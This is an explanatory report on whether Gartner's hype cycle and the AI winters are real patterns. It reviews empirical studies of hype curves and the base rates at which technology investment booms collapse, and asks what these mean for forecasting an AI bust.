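# Are hype cycles and AI winters real patterns, and should forecasters use them?

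## What are the hype cycle and the AI winter?

The hype cycle and the AI winter are two patterns that people cite when forecasting artificial intelligence (AI). The hype cycle is a curve that the research and advisory firm Gartner has used since 1995 to chart new technologies. Expectations climb to a peak, drop into a trough, and then recover as the technology comes into ordinary use. An AI winter is a sustained fall in AI funding and interest after a boom. By the usual account, there have been two, one in the 1970s and one that began in the late 1980s.

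Both ideas matter most in the middle of a boom, when forecasters must decide whether earlier booms give them reason to expect a bust. Investors have faced that question repeatedly since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. *How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?* (Ma, 2026) lists supposed omens of a bust, including each trillion-dollar milestone in the market value of the chipmaker Nvidia; the Chinese model DeepSeek, which in early 2025 raised doubts about whether AI needed so much spending on computing; and an admission by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that there was an AI bubble. Earnings kept growing, and share prices eventually reached new records. These false alarms don't rule out a bust, but they do suggest that knowing "booms end" isn't enough to forecast with, and that it's worth asking exactly what each pattern is supposed to be.

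### Gartner's curve

Jackie Fenn, a Gartner analyst, introduced the hype cycle in a January 1995 report called "When to Leap on the Hype Cycle". According to Word Spy's online dictionary entry for *hype cycle*, Fenn built on work by Howard Fosdick, who had coined the phrase "hype curve". Fenn advised companies to look early at technologies that might matter a great deal, and to wait before adopting those that offered only small improvements.

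Gartner now calls the five stages the Innovation Trigger, the Peak of Inflated Expectations, the Trough of Disillusionment, the Slope of Enlightenment and the Plateau of Productivity. *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003) describes what happens in each. The cycle starts with a breakthrough or public demonstration, when only laboratory prototypes exist. Press coverage grows, and start-ups release first products that are expensive and hard to use. At the peak, many vendors enter the market although almost nobody has adopted the technology. In the trough, some early trials fail publicly, the press loses interest, and many vendors merge or go out of business. On the slope, the surviving vendors improve their products, and more companies try the second- and third-generation versions. Adoption is often well under 5% of the potential market at the start of the slope and about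 30% at the start of the plateau.

The shape comes from adding two simpler curves. One is a bell-shaped curve of expectations, which shoot up on little evidence and then drain away. The other is an S-curve of technical maturity: flat at first, then steep, then level. Write E(t) for expectations at time t and M(t) for maturity, and the height of the hype cycle is

V(t) = E(t) + M(t)

The curve is nearly all excitement early on, when M is close to zero, and nearly all maturity later, once E has gone. The trough lies in between, when most of the excitement has gone and most of the maturity has yet to arrive. Linden and Fenn gave the same account in words, with media speculation driving the first part of the curve and gains in performance and adoption driving the second.

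Under this sum, the shape could easily fail to appear. V falls only while expectations fall faster than maturity rises. If a technology matures early and strongly enough, the rise in maturity offsets the fall in expectations and there is no trough. If it never matures, attention rises and falls without recovering, which is a hype-disappointment pattern rather than a full hype cycle. The familiar curve requires a late S-curve in maturity, and the sum doesn't guarantee that the S-curve will come late or at all.

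Expectations and maturity also have no common unit. Gartner's analysts place each technology on the curve by consensus. Linden and Fenn explained that hype mostly guides the placement in the early stages, while evidence of performance and adoption counts for more later. The curve is better understood as a diagram of informed opinion than as a plot of data.

According to Linden and Fenn, a "normal" technology takes five to eight years to pass through the cycle. A "fast-track" technology, such as text messaging, takes two to four years and skips the peak and the trough. "Long-fuse" technologies, such as e-mail and the internet, may take one or two decades. Linden and Fenn classed AI as both a long-fuse technology and a "phoenix", meaning one that keeps moving between enthusiasm and disillusionment.

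That is hard to reconcile with Linden and Fenn's statement, in the same report, that most technologies will "inevitably" go through overenthusiasm and disillusionment. They reasoned that people are the constant in the process, whatever the technology. But they also allowed for "ghost" technologies, which work but never find enough demand, and for others that a rival makes obsolete before they reach the plateau. With these exceptions, the model can fit nearly any technology's history. That may not matter to a company deciding whether to buy a product, since the advice not to buy because of the hype or walk away because of the gloom still holds. But it is a defect for a forecaster. The stated durations also range from two to twenty years, and Linden and Fenn conceded that the fastest technologies are hard to spot in advance. Several researchers have since tested whether real technologies follow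 the curve at all.

### Amara's law

The curve depicts an older idea. Roy Amara, who headed the Institute for the Future, a Californian think tank, observed that people tend to overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Futility Closet's *Amara’s Law* (2026), a short page of quotations, dates the remark to 1978, but Matt Ridley's *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…* reports that the occasion is unclear and that colleagues placed it somewhere in the 1960s or 1970s. Amara may not have been the first to make the point, since in 1965 the computing pioneer J.C.R. Licklider quoted a "modern maxim" that people expect too much of one year and too little of five or ten.

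Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026), a column written for the engineering magazine *IEEE Micro*, attributes both errors to technologists' habit of looking at the technology and ignoring the economy around it. They expect too much in the short run because they overlook how slowly products are adopted. Even a product that is plainly better in the laboratory still has to get through purchasing departments, compatibility checks, staff training and the settled routines of its users. They expect too little in the long run because they overlook what accumulates as thousands of firms experiment at once, copy what works and build on one another, producing something that no one designed.

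Digital music is the column's best example. MP3 compression worked, and the file-sharing service Napster proved that people wanted digital music, but there were no licences or payment systems to make a business of it. Revenues were falling and lawsuits were in the headlines, so an observer could reasonably have decided that digital music was overblown, but over the next two decades streaming changed how people make, distribute and pay for music.

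This is a persuasive account of why early forecasts go wrong, but it is much less useful as a forecasting rule. Amara didn't specify how many years the short run or the long run lasts. The law also concerns errors of judgment, which don't imply a bust, since people can misjudge a technology badly without anyone withdrawing money from it. And its second half applies only to technologies that turned out to matter, because one that vanished had no long-run effect to underestimate. The Digitopoly column itself reaches a modest conclusion, dismissing claims to have predicted the commercial internet that grew up after 1995.

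### The AI winter

The hype cycle describes technologies in general, while the AI winter is specific to one field. The EA Forum's reference entry *AI winter*, on a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, gives the conventional dates as 1974–1980 and 1987–1993. It calls these the periods "popularly described" as major winters, which is sensibly cautious. An archived encyclopedia article, *AI winter*, gives the same two periods and adds several smaller episodes, starting with the failure of machine translation in 1966. Some more recent accounts extend the second winter to 2000. Writers who differ by seven years over when a winter ended are probably not taking the date from an agreed series of funding figures. At least one historian also denies that the first winter happened, so the dates are best treated as a claim to test.

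An AI winter affects a whole field, whereas the trough in Gartner's hype cycle is a stage in the life of one technology. Gartner's curve also includes a recovery after the trough, while the definition of a winter sets no length for it and doesn't require a recovery. A field can recover even when one of its technologies does not. Expert systems, programs that apply hand-written rules taken from human specialists, were the main commercial form of AI in the 1980s. In 2003 Linden and Fenn listed them among the AI technologies that had shrunk to niche uses after their hype. AI as a field later boomed again with other techniques.

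### Attention, money, capability and adoption

Much of the confusion about both patterns comes from treating four quantities as one. Attention is how much people talk about a technology, which researchers usually measure by counting news articles or searches. Money covers research grants, venture capital, corporate spending and share prices. Technical capability is what the technology can do. Adoption is how many people and organisations use it, and for how much of their work. A "bust" might mean a fall in any of these.

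Spending on a technology can rise while the technology is in the trough of disillusionment, as Gartner's own publications show. BigDATAwire (2025) reported that Gartner's 2025 chart put generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, in the trough. In January 2026 Gartner (2026) put AI as a whole there "throughout 2026". In the same press release, it forecast that worldwide spending on AI would rise by 44% that year, to $2.52 trillion. Kitson (2026) reported that by September Gartner had raised its forecast to $2.7 trillion, an increase of 49.5%, or roughly $900 billion, over 2025.

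The disappointment and much of the spending came from different groups, since corporate buyers had seen projects stall while technology companies were building data centres. Gartner (2026) found in October 2026 that only 17% of organisations had deployed AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, though more than 60% expected to do so within two years. Anyone who took "trough" to mean that spending was about to fall would have been wrong, because spending rose.

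The definition of an AI winter has a similar gap, because it covers funding and interest but not whether AI systems stopped improving. Forecasters of AI capabilities therefore cannot assume that technical progress halted when funding fell in the 1970s or 1980s.

### Forecasting from past cases

To use either pattern, a forecaster has to turn history into a probability. Forecasters usually do this with a base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred in similar past cases. Those cases are called the reference class. Taking the outside view means forecasting from the record of similar cases instead of from the details of the case at hand.

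*What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) reports Gildea's study of nearly 800 technologies over three centuries. Gildea found some 200 booms that required a physical buildout, as AI now requires data centres, and three in four of them ended in a bust. A forecaster relying only on the outside view would take those booms as the reference class and their bust rate as the base rate, putting the chance of an AI bust at about 75%. The details of the case might lower that estimate. Warren and Gildea point out that in past busts infrastructure was built ahead of paying customers, whereas they estimate that revenue from AI infrastructure more than covers the yearly cost of the data centres now in service. Forecasters commonly start from the base rate and then adjust for such details, though how far to adjust is a matter of judgment.

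Choosing the class is the harder judgment, and it comes earlier. The present boom is a buildout boom, an AI boom and a computing boom. There are about 200 buildout booms in the first class but only a handful of AI booms, and even that count depends on what people at the time called AI, because they have tended to stop using the label for a technique once it works. Each class may give a different rate, and the statistics don't determine which one to use.

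Forecasters need to define the outcome as carefully as the reference class. The busts in Gildea's study were financial, with share prices falling by a median of 58% within three years of their peak. British bicycle makers of the 1890s were among them, even though bicycles stayed in use. A 75% rate of financial busts is therefore evidence about capability only if a loss of money would slow research, which forecasters would need to establish separately.

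### Three claims about a pattern

The claim that AI moves in cycles can mean several things, some much stronger than others. The weakest version is that money and interest have drained from AI after a boom at least once. Budgets and membership figures can test this, and one good case is enough to confirm it.

That the pattern recurs regularly is a stronger claim. To support it, a forecaster needs a fair number of cases, including booms that did not end in a bust, and some consistency in their timing or causes. The two generally recognized AI winters began in 1974 and 1987, and a single interval of thirteen years cannot show whether that length is typical.

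The pattern is useful to forecasters only if people who know it make better forecasts than people who don't. Regularity alone doesn't ensure this. Suppose that three in four buildout booms collapse. An investor who relied on that figure and sold in early 2023 would have missed more than three years of rising prices, even if a collapse eventually came. In October 2026 the investment strategist Dan Greenhaus, whom Ma quoted, doubted that AI companies could keep financing themselves indefinitely as interest rates rose, but he did not know whether rates had already reached the breaking point or would have to rise another quarter or half a percentage point. A forecast that others can score has to state the quantity, the size of the fall and the date, for example that worldwide spending on AI in 2028 will be at least a fifth lower than in 2027.

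## Do technologies follow the hype cycle?

Most of the technologies that researchers have traced did not follow the whole curve. Some rose in public esteem, fell and never recovered. Others had several peaks, or spread steadily without much of a bust. The most direct estimate, from The Economist in 2024, is that perhaps one technology in five goes from excitement through despondency to widespread use. That figure is rough, partly because Gartner has never defined the height of its curve in a way that outsiders can measure, and partly because successful technologies are much easier to find and study than those that vanished.

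The hype cycle starts from the safe claim that publicity for a technology peaks before the technology is useful. David Gerard, a system administrator and critic of blockchain projects, traces this claim to an article that Howard Fosdick wrote for *Enterprise Systems Journal* in 1992, three years before Gartner's first chart. Fosdick observed that publicity peaks well before a technology is any use to a company's IT department, but he did not assume that usefulness would follow. He thought only technologies "with a future" would enjoy the growth that every vendor promises. Gartner's curve adds the riskier claim that the technology recovers after the decline. Press coverage of anything new eventually falls, so a study that finds only a peak and a decline does little to confirm the curve. Forecasters need to know how often technologies recover.

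### What does the vertical axis measure?

Testing the curve requires a measurable quantity, and accounts differ on what Gartner plots. The vertical axis of Linden and Fenn's 2003 diagram is labelled "visibility". In Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Trends Beyond Technology, 2024*, it measures expectations. According to The Irish Times' *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’*, Gartner judges general confidence in an innovation by stock market activity, media mentions and client enquiries.

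Visibility, expectations and confidence can easily diverge. When a trial fails publicly, the technology may be more visible than ever while confidence in it collapses. Linden and Fenn wrote that media interest wanes in the trough "except for a few cautionary tales", and a simple count of articles would give those tales the same weight as praise.

Each technology also has its own scale of hype, as Linden and Fenn explained. Mesh networking, in which wireless devices relay data for one another, could be at the peak of its curve and still attract less hype than web services or video on demand. A technology can even hold two positions at once. In their example, speech recognition might be on the slope of enlightenment in call centres and in the trough on desktop computers. These allowances are reasonable for a company deciding what to buy, but they give an outsider no way to check a placement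 they dispute.

Fosdick's graph had a separate line for effectiveness. A reader of Gerard's article noticed that Gartner's single line follows the top of that graph, so it shows publicity up to the trough and usefulness after it. Any technology can get publicity, but only those that work have any usefulness to plot, so the part of the curve after the trough describes only successes.

### Counting articles

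Researchers outside Gartner have mostly measured attention. They count the items in a newspaper or scientific-paper database that match their search terms each year, then look at the shape of the graph. Järvenpää and Mäkinen did this for the DVD and, in *Empirically Detecting the Hype Cycle with the Life Cycle Indicators* (2008), for MP3, Bluetooth and Blu-ray. The indicators are counts of different kinds of document, such as research papers and news stories, which tend to become common at different points in a technology's life.

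Anyone can repeat a count like this, which is an advantage over a consensus of analysts. But all four technologies reached the mass market, so their histories don't show how often a technology fails to recover. To measure that, a researcher would have to choose technologies when they first attracted attention, before anyone knew how they would turn out.

Even when a technology succeeds, newspapers may write less about it either because people have lost faith in it or because it has become commonplace. Linden and Fenn acknowledged that hype typically disappears once a technology has millions of users, leaving only a few specialist magazines to cover it. A drop in articles about DVD players might therefore reflect disappointment, or just that readers were already familiar with them.

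The researcher's choices can also create or hide a recovery. If a news archive grows each year, the raw count of articles about any technology will tend to rise, so a flat share of coverage can look like a recovery. Dividing by the total number of articles corrects for this. Problems with the choice of search terms are harder to fix. Many people who made calls on Skype never used the phrase "voice over internet protocol", so a search for that phrase would miss much of the coverage they read just as the technology was becoming popular.

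In *What happens after a hype?*, Ruef and Markard (2010) compared public attention with innovation work for stationary fuel cells, which can supply buildings with electricity and heat. Attention fell after the hype, but the work continued. For anyone forecasting technical progress, this result matters more than the exact shape of the attention curve, because a forecaster who used press coverage as a proxy for effort would have wrongly predicted a halt.

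Hype may have no standard shape. In *Comparing technological hype cycles*, Van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013) studied internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors, and concluded that hype patterns "vary a lot". They also concluded that a field's ability to cope with disappointment depends on how expectations at different levels interact. For instance, patients and doctors might lose faith in one gene therapy trial but still believe that medicine will eventually correct faulty genes, and that broader belief can keep the field going.

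The three technologies also faced different obstacles. Internet telephony could use existing networks. A gene therapy has to get through clinical trials. High-temperature superconductors, which carry current without resistance at less extreme cold than earlier ones, are mostly brittle ceramics that are hard to make into wire. One timetable is unlikely to fit all three, even if much the same people were excited about them.

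### Twenty-three results, read twice

Dedehayir and Steinert's literature review, *The hype cycle model* (2016), covers 23 empirical results. The original researchers claimed to find a hype cycle in nine of them. Dedehayir and Steinert re-examined the patterns and accepted only four.

| Pattern | Results | Share of the 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Full hype cycle | 4 | 17% |
| Hype and disappointment, no recovery | 9 | 39% |
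| Multiple peaks | 6 | 26% |
| Fluctuation | 2 | 9% |
| Continuous rise | 2 | 9% |

In five of the nine cases where the original researchers saw a hype cycle, the reviewers did not. This can easily happen when nobody has fixed in advance how deep a trough must be or how far attention must recover. A stricter test would set these thresholds before anyone looks at the data. For example, it could require attention to fall by at least half from its peak, then recover half of that loss and stay at least that high for three years. The thresholds would be somewhat arbitrary, but two people applying them to the same graph would get the same answer.

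The sample is too small and too selective to treat four out of 23 as a base rate. Even if the 23 technologies had been drawn at random, a count of four would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 37%. And they almost certainly weren't drawn at random. Researchers who study hype tend to pick technologies that are famous for it and have little reason to pick ones that spread quietly, which probably explains why only two of the 23 results show a continuous rise.

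Linden and Fenn allowed for several rounds of hype before serious growth begins, for a "mini-peak" at the foot of the slope, and for a "double dip" in which the media become enthusiastic again shortly before a technology finds a larger market. If all six results with multiple peaks count as fitting the model, it accounts for ten of the 23, or 43%, which is still a minority. And if the model allows several peaks, a forecaster who sees attention fall for a second time cannot tell whether the technology is now in the trough or has another peak to come.

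The nine results showing disappointment without recovery also need some caution, because a technology that was still out of favour when the data ended might have recovered later. In 2003 Linden and Fenn listed virtual reality among the technologies that had shrunk to niche uses, and a researcher whose data ended in 2010 would probably have scored it as a permanent fall. In 2014 Facebook bought the headset maker Oculus for about $2 billion, and the excitement returned. Still, a claim that a technology will recover needs a deadline, because without one it can never be proved wrong.

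### How fast do technologies move along the curve?

Dedehayir and Steinert also tested the model against Gartner's own records. They followed 46 technologies through Gartner's reports on the utility and energy industries from 2003 to 2009, and calculated how quickly the technologies advanced from one stage to the next. The average was 0.23 stages a year. At that speed, a full cycle would take

5 stages ÷ 0.23 stages per year ≈ 22 years

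Most of the technologies never got that far, because Gartner dropped them from its reports before they reached the end of the curve.

A seven-year window is too short to support the 22-year figure. Seven annual reports contain only six intervals, and a technology moving at the average speed of 0.23 stages a year would advance about 1.4 stages in that time. The 22-year figure therefore assumes that technologies keep the same pace through stages nobody observed them completing. It also counts five moves, but getting from the first stage to the fifth takes only four, which would take about 17 years at the same speed.

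Slow technologies could also bias the average, because they stay on the charts longer and supply more observations. A technology that finished in two years might appear in only two or three reports. Energy is also an unusually slow industry, because power stations and grids last for decades and regulators influence what companies build. There is little reason to apply its rate to software.

The window does support the narrower conclusion that these technologies advanced more slowly than Linden and Fenn's estimate for a "normal" technology. Their five to eight years works out at 0.6 to 1 stage a year, so a normal technology should advance by nearly four stages in six years at a minimum. The 46 technologies in the sample advanced at little more than a third of that minimum rate. Selection could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. Either nearly everything in the energy industry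 belongs among Gartner's slow "long-fuse" technologies, or Linden and Fenn's estimate was too optimistic.

Gartner's other statements give very different durations for the cycle. On its 2024 page, Gartner says that an innovation often takes three to five years to move through it. Mark Raskino, a Gartner analyst, told The Irish Times that hype cycles can last 10 to 30 years, and that customer relationship management, the business of keeping track of customers and sales, took about 20. If a technology has just reached the bottom of the trough with half the cycle still ahead of it, it would be in ordinary use in roughly two years by the 2024 page's figure, but in five to fifteen by Raskino's.

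Another weakness of Gartner's charts as evidence for the curve is that analysts can only place technologies on it. A technology whose reputation grew steadily, without a peak, would still get a position on a curve that has one. The placements can therefore count against the model only indirectly, when a technology moves too slowly, skips a stage or disappears from the charts.

*Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites the most favourable result in the literature, from work by Kaivo-Oja (2020) on 151 emerging technologies. Most of them reportedly moved through all five stages of the hype cycle before winning widespread acceptance. This is nearly the opposite of what Dedehayir and Steinert found, and the larger sample gives it some weight. But the result depends heavily on who assigned the stages. If the stages come from Gartner's charts, a technology's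 agreement with the curve is partly built into the data. Independent measures of attention and adoption would be much stronger evidence.

### The technologies that disappeared

*8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), by Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist at Icon Ventures, reviews how accurate Gartner's old charts were. Mullany had done a quick search for an earlier review and found nothing useful. The main analysis covers every Gartner chart of emerging technologies from 2000 to 2016. More than 200 technologies appeared on these charts, more than 50 of them in only one year. Mullany concluded that "the median technology doesn't obey the Hype Cycle", a conclusion Gerard quotes with approval.

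The technologies on Gartner's first chart, from 1995, had very different outcomes. Object-oriented programming, a way of organising software, has become commonplace. The public has forgotten emergent computing. Speech recognition looked almost ready at the time but took decades longer to mature.

The charts also missed major technologies, or added them only when they were already well advanced. Gerard's example is the smartphone, which appeared on the slope of enlightenment in 2006, apparently without having passed through the peak. Analysts choose technologies for these charts largely because people are already talking about them, so the charts include too many technologies that had a burst of publicity and too few that spread quietly.

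Mullany blamed faulty memory for the curve's intuitive appeal. Because of hindsight bias, people unconsciously improve their recollection of what they once predicted. They also remember the technologies that succeeded, since they are surrounded by them, and forget the ones that failed. This survivorship bias can make recovery seem normal even when most technologies fail. Suppose 100 technologies fall into the trough and 40 recover. Years later, someone remembers 36 of the 40 recoveries but only 12 of the 60 failures. Of the 48 technologies they remember, three-quarters recovered, although the true rate was 40%.

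Gartner's lists can lead readers into the same error, because each new edition replaces the missing technologies with new ones, and a reader who sees only the latest chart can't tell what was removed. But not every technology that disappears from the lists has failed. Linden and Fenn described several other ways for a technology to vanish as a category. Push technology, which delivers information to users without waiting for them to ask, became a feature of other products. Grid computing, which pools the power of many machines, split into commercial and scientific versions. Analysts may also drop an entry just to make room for another.

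The 50-odd technologies that appear only once are especially hard to classify, because a single position on the cycle can't show movement. As an illustration, suppose a list has 200 technologies, 50 of which appear only once, and 40 of the other 150 complete the cycle. Counting the 50 as failures gives a completion rate of 20%, while leaving them out gives 27%. The true rate could lie between those figures or above them, depending on what happened to the technologies after Gartner stopped listing them.

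### The Economist's estimates

*Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (The Economist, August 2024) extended Mullany's analysis and estimated that perhaps a fifth of technologies go through innovation, excitement and despondency before reaching widespread adoption. Many others come into wide use without this cycle, and some go from boom to bust and do not recover. The article estimated that six in ten technologies that fall into the trough do not rise again.

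With a little arithmetic, these two numbers yield a third. Let T be the share of all technologies that enter the trough. Four in ten of those rise again. If the technologies that rise again are the same ones that complete the cycle, then

0.4 × T = 0.2, so T = 0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.5

Out of every 100 technologies, about 20 would then fall into the trough and recover, 30 would fall in and stay there, and 50 would never enter it. These figures don't show how many of those 50 succeeded quietly and how many failed without ever attracting much excitement.

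This calculation works only if both of The Economist's figures refer to the same set of technologies. The result also depends on the 20% figure, which The Economist qualifies with "perhaps". If 15% of technologies complete the cycle, 37.5% enter the trough, and if 25% do, 62.5% enter it. Finally, the calculation assumes that every technology that rises out of the trough reaches widespread use. If some don't, the 20% figure implies that more than half of all technologies enter the trough.

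The Economist estimates that a technology in the trough has a 40% chance of recovering, so the hype cycle gives little reason to expect that a particular one will. Gerard complains that promoters of Bitcoin and blockchain cite the curve as evidence that a slump is only a stage on the way to success, and points out that a technology in the trough lacks evidence that it will recover. If the estimate is right, predicting recovery for every technology in the trough would be wrong more often than right, but predicting that none will recover would still be wrong 40% of the time.

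The figures are less helpful in the middle of a boom. A forecaster then wants to know how likely a technology at its peak is to fall, which depends on how many technologies peak at all. If all of them peak and half enter the trough, the chance is 50%. If half still enter the trough but only 60% peak, and every trough follows a peak, the chance is 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or 83%. The Economist's two estimates are compatible with either answer, so a forecaster can't use them to tell whether excitement about a particular technology is about to collapse.

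Dedehayir and Steinert's review gives some support to the recovery rate. If we exclude results with multiple peaks, fluctuation or continuous growth, 13 results show a rise and a fall, and four of those (31%) show a recovery. That is fairly close to 40%, considering that one figure comes largely from measures of attention and the other from an extension of work on Gartner's lists. However, neither sample is random, and some of the technologies that looked finished may still recover. A forecaster could reasonably start from a recovery rate between 30% and 50%, then revise it based on the details of the technology.

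### Newer reviews and models

Research from 2025 and 2026 has questioned and explained the curve more than it has measured how often technologies follow it. In a systematic literature review, *Does Gartner's Hype Cycle Theory Match Practice?*, Badenhorst, Mashabane and colleagues (2025) found that academic researchers view the hype cycle differently from people in industry. They identified inconsistencies in how Gartner applies the cycle and flaws in its methods and information gathering. They also thought the cycle oversimplified complex events, though they saw some benefits. Their main recommendation, thirty years after Gartner introduced the curve, was that someone should develop a mathematical version of the model and support it with evidence.

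*Modeling Hype*, a 2026 simulation study, links what a technology can do, what people expect of it, how much the media amplify those expectations, and how many people adopt it. In the model, expectations adjust towards perceived performance, but media coverage and social signals can push them higher. Adoption influences how much gets reinvested, and reinvestment improves the technology, with diminishing returns as the technology approaches its performance limits.

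In preliminary runs, these links were enough to produce something like Gartner's hype cycle. Expectations overshot, adoption slowed for a while after performance disappointed, and then both the technology and its prospects improved. The depth and timing of the disillusionment depended strongly on how responsive the media were, how long people took to adjust their expectations, and how quickly the technology improved with experience. This fits the variety that van Lente and colleagues found in real cases, and it suggests that forecasters should estimate these quantities for each technology instead of assuming a standard curve. But the modellers had not yet calibrated the simulation with industry evidence, so it shows that a hype cycle can arise this way but not how often one does.

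Akiyama, Long and Yoshida (2026) offer a second model in *Mirage of maturity*. They argue that social dynamics alone can produce the same rise, fall and recovery, whether or not the technology matures or spreads. If they are right, even a textbook hype cycle in a count of news articles would be weak evidence that a technology had matured, since people may return to an idea because others are returning to it. To find out whether the technology has improved, a forecaster would have to measure its performance directly, or look at how many people use it and for what.

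### What is left for the curve to predict?

Gartner has never claimed as much for the curve as some of its users do. Fenn calls it "a mirror held up to reality", meaning that it helps people recognise something that happens anyway. Linden and Fenn described it as a useful educational tool, but told companies that other methods, such as scorecards that rate technologies against one another, were more effective for setting priorities. Gartner's analysts also hear from thousands of clients and vendors, so their private judgement of a technology's prospects may well be better than any an outsider could form by counting newspaper articles.

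In 1999 Fenn's Gartner colleague Alexander Drobik used the curve to predict the dot-com bust, which Fenn regards as a validation of the tool. The prediction was correct, but one well-known success is weak evidence without a record of the predictions that failed. It also concerned the fall, and there is less evidence for the recovery that the curve predicts afterward.

Gartner accepts that not every technology recovers. Its 2024 page includes the caveat that "some fall off along the way", and the 2018 version of its explanatory report, which Gerard cites, has a category for innovations that will be "obsolete before plateau". These concessions make the model more accurate but, like the exceptions that Linden and Fenn allowed, they remove most of what it predicts about technologies in general.

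Dedehayir and Steinert suggested that researchers look for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within existing models of a technology's life cycle, without assuming that Gartner's sequence has to appear. For forecasters, that would mean replacing the single curve with separate estimates of how likely a technology is to have a peak, how likely it is to fall afterwards, and how likely it is to recover within, say, ten years. The Economist's figures are a first attempt at some of these estimates.

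Gartner's charts contain forecasts that would help fill in the rest. Each technology is labelled with an estimate of how many years it will take to reach the plateau, or a warning that it won't get there. These estimates are far more specific than the curve, and anyone with the old charts could check them against what happened. Technologies that Gartner put two to five years from the plateau should mostly have reached it within five. If six in ten technologies in the trough never recover, well-calibrated charts should have marked about six in ten of those in the trough as "obsolete before plateau".

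## How often do investment booms around new technologies collapse?

In the samples closest to AI's situation, between half and three-quarters of technology booms ended in a crash in share prices. The rate depends heavily on which booms a researcher includes and how far prices must fall to count as a crash. The crashes usually hurt investors more than they hurt the technology. In two of the most famous, in British railways in the 1840s and the internet around 2000, people used the technology more each year while shares in the companies behind it lost at least two-thirds of their value.

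### Technologies that never had a bubble

Most histories of bubbles select cases where a bubble occurred, so they can't show how often a new technology avoids one. Goldfarb and Kirsch (2019) tried to correct this in *Bubbles and Crashes* by studying 58 major innovations from 1850 to 1970. They drew these from the literature on "long waves", which are supposed rises and falls in economic activity lasting several decades, and chose them for their economic importance, whether or not anyone had speculated in them. They then read newspapers and business histories from the time, and pieced together share prices where no index existed.

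Some very important technologies never had a boom. Goldfarb and Kirsch found no speculation in insulin, even though it transformed the treatment of diabetic children. Polyester and the laser didn't have a boom and bust either.

Goldfarb and Kirsch identify four conditions that make a bubble more likely. The first is uncertainty about who will make money. In the early 1920s, department stores ran radio stations to attract shoppers, while the Radio Corporation of America ran them to sell radio sets, and nobody knew which part of the business would be profitable. The second is the presence of "pure plays", companies whose fortunes depend almost entirely on the technology and whose shares investors can buy. The third is a persuasive story, especially when a dramatic event spreads it. After Charles Lindbergh flew across the Atlantic, for example, 127 airline and aircraft companies sold shares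 to the public. The fourth is a large number of novice investors, who are less likely to realise how little anyone knows.

Their best example is arc lighting, an early form of electric street lighting, because it had a bubble in London but not in Cleveland. Charles Brush demonstrated it in Cleveland in 1879, and wealthy local businessmen financed his company through personal contacts and rarely traded the shares. In London, small investors could buy shares in lighting companies on the stock exchange and had up to two weeks to pay. British electrical companies registered £9 million of authorised capital in the first five months of 1882, and in May the main Brush company lost £600,000 of its market value in three days.

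Goldfarb and Kirsch's definition of a bubble includes two of their four proposed causes. They call any large rise and fall in prices a "boom and bust episode", and reserve "bubble" for episodes that came with an influx of novices and an identifiable story. Finding novices in most bubbles therefore proves little. A fairer test would be whether the four conditions predict large price falls, regardless of who invested.

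Even price falls can be hard to classify. Goldfarb and Kirsch found that American Bell Telephone shares rose from $145 in October 1881 to $296 in March 1883, fell to $150 by the summer of 1884, and later recovered to between $200 and $230. An investor who bought at the peak had lost about half their money by the summer of 1884, but one who bought in 1881 and held on did well. The fall may have reflected reasonable worries about Bell's patents, which were still in court.

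Goldfarb and Kirsch acknowledge that the four conditions didn't always produce a bubble in their original sample. They also tried the model on 30 more recent technologies, and Robert H. Smith School of Business' *New Book Identifies Four-Factor Model for Predicting Next Crash* (2019), a press release from their own university, describes it as succeeding every time. But the conditions don't show when a bubble will happen. In Maryland Today's *Exploring Bubble Trouble*, an interview from the same month, nearly four years before ChatGPT, Goldfarb said a bubble was "certainly" forming in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data.

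### How large is the base rate?

*Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (Sorescu et al., 2018) examined 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000 and found bubbles in the share prices of the companies behind 73% of them. This is close to the three in four that Gildea found for booms requiring a physical buildout. Both samples may have survivorship bias, because a list of "major" innovations tends to leave out technologies that attracted a lot of money and then vanished.

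Starting from share prices avoids this problem. In *Bubbles for Fama*, Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2016) searched all US industries since 1928 and found 41 cases in which an industry's shares had at least doubled in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. In 22 of them (54%), prices fell by at least 40% at some point in the next two years. The probability of such a crash increased with the size of the rise, from 19% after a rise of 50% relative to the market to 81% after a rise of 150%.

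Whole stock markets are much less prone to collapse. *Bubble Investing* (Goetzmann, 2015) studied national markets since the start of the 20th century. Of the markets that doubled in real terms within a year, 6.9% halved in the following year and 17.2% halved within five years.

| Study | Booms counted | What counts as a collapse | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gildea | About 200 technology booms with a physical buildout | Financial bust | About 75% |
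| Sorescu and colleagues | 51 major innovations | Bubble in the parent company's shares | 73% |
| Greenwood and colleagues | 41 steep rises in US industries | Fall of 40% within two years | 54% |
| Goetzmann | National markets that doubled in a year | Halving within five years | 17% |

These rates are compatible because a national market contains many industries, some of which will hold up when others crash, and because a 40% fall is easier to reach than a halving. For a boom concentrated in AI companies, the industry figure is the most useful of the four. It has a clear threshold and a deadline, and it doesn't require anyone to decide which technologies were important.

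This figure is still rough. Even if the 41 cases were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 68%. They aren't independent, because software, computer hardware, electronic equipment and measuring equipment count as separate cases in the late 1990s although they were part of one boom.

Despite the 54% crash rate, Greenwood and colleagues found that average returns after a steep rise were about the same as the market's, because the industries that didn't crash often kept climbing, so the crash rate alone was not a reason to sell. Health shares more than doubled between 1976 and 1978, then rose by over 65% a year for three more years. In the 22 cases that did crash, prices gained another 29% before peaking, an average of 5.8 months after the rise first met the threshold.

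Booms were more likely to end in a crash when prices were volatile, when prices had accelerated sharply, when companies were issuing a lot of new shares, or when newer firms' shares had risen more than older firms'. Sales growth did not help distinguish the booms that crashed from those that didn't. This should make forecasters cautious about treating fast-growing AI revenue as protection against a fall in share prices.

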